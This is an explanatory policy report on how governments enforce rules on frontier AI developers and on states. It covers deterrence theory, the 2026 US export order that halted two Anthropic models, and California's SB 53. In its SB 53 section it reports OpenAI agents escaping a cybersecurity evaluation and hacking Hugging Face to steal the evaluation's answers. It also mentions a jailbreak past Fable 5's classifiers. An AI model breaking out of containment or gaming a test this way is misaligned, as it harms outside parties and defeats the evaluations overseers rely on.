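# How governments can compel frontier AI developers to comply or halt, and what enforcement exists between states

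## What does it take to enforce a rule on a company or on a state?

National and regional laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, while international agreements apply to states. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of these models come from the United States and China, but their risks are global. A government can fine a developer on its own territory or issue a halt order, a binding instruction to stop developing, running or offering a model. It has far fewer ways to enforce its rules if the developer is in another country, or if the party at fault is that country's government.

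Compliance, enforcement and verification are separate things, though they are often discussed together. *Compliance and Enforcement*, a course unit on arms control (Hoffberger-Pippan, Jakob and Klymova, 2025), defines compliance as adherence to a rule. Compliance comes in degrees, and a party can fall short because it lacks the capacity, interprets the text differently or means to cheat. Enforcement is what an authority does to secure adherence, whether by deterring a breach, punishing it or bringing the violator back into compliance. Verification is checking whether a party keeps to the rule, through inspection, records or technical measurement. Each can occur without the others. Many treaties have high compliance despite weak means of enforcement, and an inspector can prove a breach without the violator facing any consequences.

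### The five steps

Enforcement, wherever it happens, needs five things in order:

1. A rule that applies to the party and is clear enough to break.
2. Detection of the breach.
3. A finding, by someone entitled to make it, that the breach occurred.
4. An order or a penalty.
5. Force, or a loss the party cares about, behind that order or penalty.

A penalty needs further measures behind it because the offender may ignore it. A parking ticket, for example, only creates a duty to pay, as the legal scholars Hathaway and Shapiro explain in *Outcasting* (2011). If the driver ignores the ticket, the police may seize the car, or the law may require the driver's employer to withhold wages. An employer that refuses can face a fine or lose its licence. In the end, officials can close the business, jail its chief executive for contempt of court, or go in and take the money. Hathaway and Shapiro call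 this sequence an enforcement chain.

National AI law often lacks some of the provisions needed for enforcement. Schwab and colleagues coded 127 AI prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. None defines a capability level at which it takes effect, and 56 per cent do not indicate who would notice a breach. Provisions that do deal with detection usually rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14 per cent of them name an outside monitor. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models in these jurisdictions have the power to act on what they find.

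Duties to report serious incidents have the same problem. Schwab and colleagues treat such a duty as enforceable only if it has an addressee, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, three have both a deadline and a consequence. This is a count of legal texts, and a regulator may well catch breaches under older general powers, but the texts themselves give developers little reason to worry about enforcement.

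### Why a company faces all five and a state does not

A government can enforce a rule on a company in its jurisdiction without the company's consent. Courts can rule against the company in its absence, and officials can reach its bank accounts, offices and staff. In EU law, for example, Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (*Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions*) makes European Commission decisions that impose a payment on "persons other than States" enforceable under the civil procedure of the country where the payment is collected. The national authority checks only that the document is authentic, and only the EU's Court of Justice can suspend enforcement. Article 299 does not provide for such enforcement against states.

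Enforcement can also reach the people who run the firm. In British finance, breaches of the conduct rules for senior managers must be reported to the regulator and can lead to penalties, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). The paper cautions that regulators struggle to justify a stringent penalty for an isolated failure, because no system of governance prevents every failure. Many regulators are also lenient with firms that followed official guidance, so a duty that looks absolute amounts in practice to something like due diligence.

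The five steps work on a state only so far as it has consented to them or other states are willing to act. A state may not be bound by the rule at all. India and Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so the tests broke no treaty obligation, although the UN Security Council condemned them unanimously. Detection depends heavily on inspectors whom the state has agreed to admit. EUNPDC eLearning's *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement* describes the finding as a political decision that states make, drawing on the inspectors' technical work. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but any of its five permanent members can veto one.

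Even the stronger international bodies rely on states to enforce their rulings. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must accept its adjudication of disputes, which is rare between states. Yet if the losing state ignores a ruling, the WTO can only authorise the injured state to retaliate with tariffs. The injured state then has to decide whether a trade fight is worth it.

Hathaway and Shapiro argue that law can be enforced by shutting offenders out of the benefits of cooperation, which they call outcasting. Medieval Iceland and the medieval church enforced their law this way, and trade sanctions do much the same to states. Sceptics such as the American diplomat John Bolton conclude that treaties are not law at all, since nobody exists to compel performance. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that this takes the modern state, with its police and prisons, as the only model of enforcement.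 Because of their argument, the last of the five steps includes loss as well as force. They concede that exclusion hurts only a party with something to lose from it, and that it favours powerful states over weak ones.

### When a penalty deters and when it becomes a price

How large must the threatened loss be? The standard answer comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person breaks a rule when the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Let Y be the income from the breach, F the penalty, p the probability of conviction and U the value that the offender puts on money. The expected utility of the breach is then

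p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For a firm that weighs only money and is indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − pF. If G is what the firm gains by breaching rather than complying, it complies when

p × F > G.

In a hypothetical case, a developer can earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model without a legally required safety test. The civil penalty, a sum owed to the state without any criminal conviction, is $1 billion. If the chance of paying it is 10 per cent, the expected penalty is $100 million and breaking the law is profitable. The break-even point is 20 per cent. At 25 per cent, the expected penalty is $250 million, so the firm runs the test. Legislators could achieve the same effect on this firm by leaving the probability at 10 per cent and raising the penalty to $2.5 billion.

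In Becker's model, the cheapest way to deter a risk-neutral offender is a tiny probability of an enormous fine, because detection costs money and fines cost society almost nothing. This approach has limits, since a company cannot pay more than it owns and officials will hesitate to impose a ruinous fine for a modest breach. Offenders who enjoy a gamble also respond more to the probability of conviction, while cautious ones respond more to the size of the penalty.

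In many existing laws, the probability of a penalty is a weaker deterrent than its size. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same inequality to India's data protection law, adding lost reputation to the fine. It uses illustrative figures of 100 million rupees a year for the cost of compliance, 2.5 billion for the maximum fine and 1 billion for the reputational loss. On those assumptions, a company complies if the joint probability of a breach, its detection and a sanction is above roughly 3 per cent. With fines that large, compliance depends on the regulator's ability to detect breaches, and an underfunded regulator may not reach even 3 per cent.

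Now suppose that the developer's gain is $2 billion and the penalty is still $1 billion. Even certain detection no longer deters the firm, because it can pay the penalty and come out $1 billion ahead.

This can happen with small sums as well. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay on. When the centres introduced a fine, the number of late parents rose significantly, and it did not fall again when they withdrew the fine. A payment can therefore change what people take a rule to mean, though a company with a legal department, unlike these parents, might calculate from the start. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, a summary of work by the legal scholar Robert Cooter, distinguishes a sanction from a price by the jump in cost that a sanction creates at the forbidden line.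 It also notes that most people obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable sanction, so the calculating firm is something of a worst case.

A halt order reduces the gain from a breach. Suppose the $2 billion would arrive evenly over twenty months, and the regulator detects the breach and stops the release after two. The firm has earned $200 million and owes a $1 billion fine, so it loses $800 million, whereas with the fine alone it would have made $1 billion. On average, the breach is unprofitable if the chance of detection is above about 71 per cent. That rate is still hard to achieve, but with the fine alone the breach would be profitable even if detection were certain.

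A halt order also ends the conduct directly, apart from any deterrent effect. Becker observed that replacing fines with prison similarly reduces offences, at least for a time, because offenders cannot commit them while imprisoned. This matters when a firm has misjudged the risks of its conduct, or is too convinced of its product to weigh them. But this depends on what happens to a company that ignores the order. If the penalty is a fixed sum, the company can treat that too as a price of continuing, so the final enforcement steps, seizures and contempt proceedings, matter more for a halt order than for a fine.

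### The escalating ladder

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue in *Responsive Regulation* that a regulator with one overwhelming power and little else would be weak, so severe laws can result in little regulation. Their example is an agency whose only effective sanction against a television station is to withdraw its licence. Taking a station off the air is so drastic that the agency could justify it only for the most extraordinary offence. Station owners know this and can ignore any lesser sanction.

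They propose a series of increasingly severe responses, drawn as a pyramid because most enforcement activity should take place at the bottom. The regulator begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes. Above prosecution comes a temporary shutdown or suspension of the licence, and at the top is permanent revocation. The regulator moves up when the firm resists and back down when it cooperates, so each refusal brings a slightly harsher response that the public will accept as proportionate.

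The ladder also discourages delay. A rational firm may put off complying even with a rule that costs little to follow, because negotiating postpones the cost and may win concessions. That incentive disappears if every month of stalling brings the firm closer to a shutdown. The higher the ladder goes, the less the regulator should need its upper rungs, since a firm that can see where resistance leads has reason to settle early. Ayres and Braithwaite think persuasion works better when backed by a credible threat, and that cutting off the top of the ladder would damage cooperation at the bottom. They apply the same logic to whole industries, where the government starts with self-regulation and moves towards direct rules with automatic punishment if companies abuse the freedom.

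The enforcement pyramid has been very influential, and not only because of its merits. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that it appealed to regulators partly because it endorsed their professional discretion, and that its success drew attention away from the larger questions Ayres and Braithwaite had raised about regulating capitalist economies.

Escalating sanctions gradually is difficult with AI because it takes time and repeated dealings, and it assumes that the early breaches are survivable. If a developer's first serious breach could do irreversible harm, a regulator that must begin with a letter may act too late. Ayres and Braithwaite did not claim that the same sequence of sanctions suits every field, and letting a regulator start with severe sanctions when the danger is great enough is consistent with their argument.

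### Effectiveness and robustness

How well an enforcement arrangement works depends partly on its effectiveness, which is how far behaviour changes because of a rule and its enforcement. This differs from compliance, which is how far behaviour matches the rule. If a law requires a test that every developer already runs, compliance is perfect but the law has changed nothing. A stricter law that leads half of the developers to add a test they would otherwise have skipped is much more effective, even if the other half ignore it.

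Robustness is how well an arrangement keeps working when a powerful member resists, blocks or leaves it. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues apply the term to norms, which can survive open violation if other states condemn it or respond, but tend to erode if nobody reacts. Institutions are more vulnerable, because one member may hold a veto or supply most of the pressure to comply. Within a country, a company that the government depends on poses a similar problem.

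The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran offered relief from sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme, which international inspectors checked. UN sanctions could return if Iran broke the terms, but nothing in the agreement could keep the United States from leaving, and it left in 2018. In 2019, according to EUNPDC eLearning, Iran openly resumed activities that the agreement prohibited. The American exit may not fully explain this, since Western governments had already suspected Iran of violations.

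## What happened when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off two models?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter telling Anthropic, an American developer, that it now needed a licence to give foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of the world's most capable AI models. Nobody had accused Anthropic of breaking a rule. The company switched both models off for everyone within hours, and the department withdrew the requirement eighteen days later. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market.

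### Launch and shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic was cautious because the underlying model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous.

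Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their report reached the government. An administration official told the news site Axios that officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, failed, and turned to export law (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

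The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal charges if the company disobeyed. An Anthropic customer later alleged in court that the company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

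The order required a licence only for foreigners' access, so Anthropic could legally have kept serving Americans. But it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Its older models stayed available. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the two models at the time, was among those that lost access. Anthropic could still develop the models with its American staff.

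### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side in public, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts. According to Sacks, a "highly credible" partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, officials asked the company to fix it or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the flaw was serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable, and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

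The official who spoke to Axios also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might happen within weeks. This reason would apply even if Anthropic had done nothing wrong, because officials would want time to close holes in government networks that any developer's new tool could find.

Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration it had reviewed showed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Before the launch, the US government, the British institute and private testers had helped Anthropic attack the safeguards for thousands of hours. None of them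 found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models over a single one would stop almost all new releases.

Anthropic's fuller account of 30 June added that, in one case, Fable 5 had found a vulnerability and also written code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic repeated the tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit. This is good evidence that the Amazon report revealed no unique danger, although it comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from that conclusion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's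 Claude Mythos 5*.

The government's evidence is harder to judge. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

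The disagreement is partly about what should trigger a control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches. A government can ask whether a model adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, which was essentially Anthropic's test, or it can act whenever a model has a sensitive capability, even if rival models have it too. The second approach could cover nearly every frontier model, but Hoefer takes it seriously because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. He also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic said the government never raised this concern. If it was the real reason for the order, comparing Fable 5 with other public models did not address it.

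### The terms on which the models came back

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick lifted part of the order on 26 June. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that the company's engagement had "yielded significant progress". Anthropic could now offer Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff could use it again. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 was the less protected model, but it presumably returned first because the government could identify everyone who would get it.

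On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers" but not to extensive safety testing, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier. The company reported that the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

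The company gave undertakings in return. In the withdrawal letter, Lutnick wrote that it had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". Anthropic published a longer list of commitments:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, designated agencies get early access to the model and its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
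- Anthropic will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for tests.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

These promises go far beyond repairing one flaw. Some build on testing arrangements that Anthropic already had with the government, so not all of them resulted from the order. Neither Anthropic's list nor the passage of Lutnick's letter that Reuters quoted sets a penalty for breaking them. The pressure to keep them comes from the possibility of another letter. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to show models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now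 know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not use it. Ayres and Braithwaite's ladder also combines persuasion with a severe sanction in reserve, but it has several rungs in between.

### How the order worked in law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which set out the rules. Exporters can normally look up an item on a public control list. The Biden administration added model weights to that list in January 2025. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The Trump administration did not enforce the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

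Lutnick used a quicker instrument, the "is informed" letter, which the department sends to tell one company that it needs a licence for a given export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment, and the department does not publish the letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent them fairly regularly to American chip and equipment makers to restrict sales to particular customers in China, often before issuing broader public rules. Unlike those letters, the one to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

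Lutnick cited two legal powers. One is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1). Subsection (a) of that section requires an interagency process, including a public comment period, to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Subsection (b)(1) requires the department to control the technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and permits interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence. The natural reading is that the technology must be identified through the interagency process before the department sends the letter.

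Kessler said at the hearing that the letter had gone through no interagency review and needed none, because the State, Defense and Energy departments have to review licence applications but not "is informed" letters. He may well be right about who must approve a letter, but that does not settle whether anyone had identified Anthropic's models, or models like them, under subsection (a).

The other power, § 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with foreign military intelligence. The rule names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and adds two further groups of countries. Lutnick's order applied to all foreign persons, including Canadians and Britons. One argument for such a wide ban is that a spy can open an account from anywhere. But the law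 firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose, though it thought the public record gave the government a factual basis for concern.

The order reached people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the rule, an engineer in California who shows controlled source code to a Canadian colleague in the same office has exported it to Canada. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons.

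Enforcement usually follows the breach of an existing rule. This letter created the rule, applied it to one company and attached criminal penalties, all on the same evening. The department did not have to prove any misconduct, but it did have to be dealing with an export, and its claim that it was is the weakest part of its case.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, their question goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, but the model stays on those servers. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might be controlling in this exchange.

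The first is the weights, which fit export law best because they are the technology itself and a company could send them abroad as a file. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on the weights would have applied only to the foreign employees who handle them. It might also have kept away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The second is the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of certain items, and some answers might meet that definition, such as instructions for building a controlled hacking tool. An answer is clearly released, because the user receives it. But this argument would justify controls only on dangerous answers, and most answers have nothing to do with hacking. To support a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block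 the dangerous ones. The letter also imposed the licence requirement on the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not mention individual outputs or identify any controlled item that they would help someone build.

The order could shut out ordinary foreign users only if it covered remote access itself, and past practice weighs against that. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Users of Fable 5 see neither its weights nor its code. Companies have widely relied on the opinions, which Mayer Brown notes are still on the bureau's website. In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

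The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can transfer much of what a model can do, using the model becomes harder to distinguish from obtaining it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, expects this distinction to keep weakening as more capabilities reach users through the cloud.

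Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot. An expert can, with enough effort, work back from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code. By the same reasoning, a chat with a model should not count as a release just because someone could distil the model from many chats. The comparison is weaker for a determined laboratory making millions of queries, but the order was not limited to such users.

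The department's position is harder still because the regulations do not cover published software, and Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the general public. This exception may not apply, since the company had published only access to the model, not the model itself. But the government can hardly argue this without weakening its own case, which treats access as equivalent to the model. The exception would not help Anthropic with Mythos 5, which went to a few selected partners.

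The other exception protects "informational materials" and comes from the Berman Amendment, which limits the president's emergency economic powers. Harvard Law Review describes the export regulations as lacking this limit, but Section 4817(b)(4) bars the department from using its emerging-technology power on anything described in the code section containing the amendment. The limit therefore seems to apply to one of the two powers Lutnick cited, if a model or its answers count as informational material. No court has decided whether they do.

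In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would close the gap by extending export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending when the department lifted the order. Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. The bill is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has, but together with the bureau's own opinions it makes the claim that access is an export look weak. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least "facially plausible". That seems fair for a control on weights, but Harvard Law Review's phrase "novel and uncertain" better describes the ban that the department actually imposed.

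### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers went to court. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington to have the order set aside. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export and emergency statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

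The judge never ruled on those arguments. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". An order that lasts eighteen days can do serious damage and still end before a court rules on the main question. The company with the strongest reason to sue may also prefer to stay on good terms with the officials who can lift the order.

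Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked which legal powers he relied on, what evidence showed a military-intelligence risk, and whether other models had the same capability. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem before the order, what would persuade the department to lift it, and who would decide. They requested a reply by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls. A statute that let the government halt models could settle most of these questions in advance. The order had no end date, and Anthropic had no published standard to meet.

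This lack of process made it hard to dispel the suspicion that the government was singling Anthropic out. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply chain risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record behind that designation as "slim", although a divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, but two weeks later it asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, which suggests a broader worry about such models.

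The order was effective in the narrow sense that Anthropic changed its conduct within hours and its safeguards within weeks. Whether it made anyone safer depends on the disputed jailbreak. Rozenshtein pointed out that a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry, which gave the government its own reason to settle quickly.

At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked Kessler whether Congress should examine his bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

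## What other powers do US authorities have, and which are proposed?

No US statute lets an authority halt an AI model just because it is dangerous. The export order against Anthropic relied on a foreign trade law, and officials who want to act on other grounds have to use laws on consumer fraud, defence production or government purchasing. Three states have written laws for frontier developers, but these mainly require disclosure.

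| What the power can do | Where it comes from | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Make a developer disclose its safety plans and incidents | State frontier AI laws; Defense Production Act | Narrow definitions and small penalties |
| Make a developer pay, change a product or delete a model | State consumer suits; Federal Trade Commission orders | Needs a violation of consumer law |
| Cut a developer off from government business | Procurement law | The model stays available to everyone else |
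| Block dealings with foreigners | Export controls; emergency economic powers | Needs a foreign element |

### State transparency laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to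 the National Law Review.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check their claims. A company can therefore break the law by departing from a framework it wrote itself, so a developer that promises little has fewer commitments to breach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) nevertheless defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

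The penalties are small. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but this section sets no penalty for them. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

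For a developer right at the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2 per cent of annual revenue,

or about seventeen and a half hours of sales. A hypothetical developer with revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million in 26 minutes. By Becker's reasoning, the penalty for a single violation deters such a company only if it stands to gain less than $1 million, even when detection is certain. Penalties for several violations add up, but this developer would need to commit 200 of them before it owed 1 per cent of its revenue. Public embarrassment may well worry it more.

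The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The escaped agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the evaluation. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

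California's emergency officials told a legislative hearing in August that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law defines a critical incident largely by death or injury. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that the definition also covers a model that deceptively bypasses its developer's controls, but only outside testing and only if this significantly increases catastrophic risk. The hack hit another company's servers, but it fell below the threshold because nobody was hurt and the agents had started out in a test.

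California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the hack. But as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have brought an action under SB 53, and the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying. That month OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

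State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener has an interest in defending his own bill, but the audits would have addressed a real weakness. The outside researchers who examined the hack worked on OpenAI's terms, which limited them to an 18-day period and kept them from assessing the company's safeguards. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that the public learned of the recent incidents only through voluntary disclosures, independent research, government evaluators and the companies that AI agents had breached.

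Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's equivalent, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, so New York may be able to tighten some requirements without new legislation. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

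These laws may not last in their present form. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government that actively opposes state regulation of frontier AI, and several bills now before Congress would override some of that regulation.

### Consumer suits and the deletion of models

State attorneys general can also use older and broader laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry.

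A state can sue a company for misleading its customers regardless of how much computing power the company used or whether an incident happened during a test. If the state wins, a court can usually order the company to change its product as well as pay, and a company that defies the court risks contempt proceedings. But these cases take years and concern harm that has already happened, so they would do little about a model whose danger becomes clear a week before its release.

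The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and it has made companies delete AI models. In 2021 it found that Everalbum, a photo storage company, had misled customers about its use of facial recognition. The settlement required the company to delete the models and algorithms it had built with customers' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built on children's data, and in 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar requirement over facial recognition.

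Deletion takes away what the company gained from the breach, which a fixed fine may not do. But none of these three orders involved a frontier developer. Training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the data come from very many sources. Destroying such a model over one improperly obtained dataset would be so drastic that the FTC might hesitate to order it, much as Ayres and Braithwaite's broadcasting regulator hesitated to take a station off the air.

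The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. If the company later violates an FTC order, the agency can seek more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of continued disobedience counts as a separate violation. The FTC's willingness to act also changes with the administration. In December 2025 it set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in line with President Trump's policy of removing burdens on AI.

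### Emergency powers and government contracts

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president allocate scarce materials and make companies put government orders first. It also lets the government demand information from an industry. President Biden used that power in October 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The act exists to secure production, so it is poorly suited to stopping a product. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models without the company's usage restrictions.

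Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can block transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. This power could reach a foreign developer, or an American developer's dealings with foreigners, more easily than it could reach an American company selling to Americans. Another obstacle is the act's exception for informational materials, which federal judges partly relied on in 2020 when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. Congress passed a law in 2024 aimed specifically at the app, and the Supreme Court upheld it. A halt order based on emergency powers would probably be much easier to challenge than one based on a statute written for the purpose.

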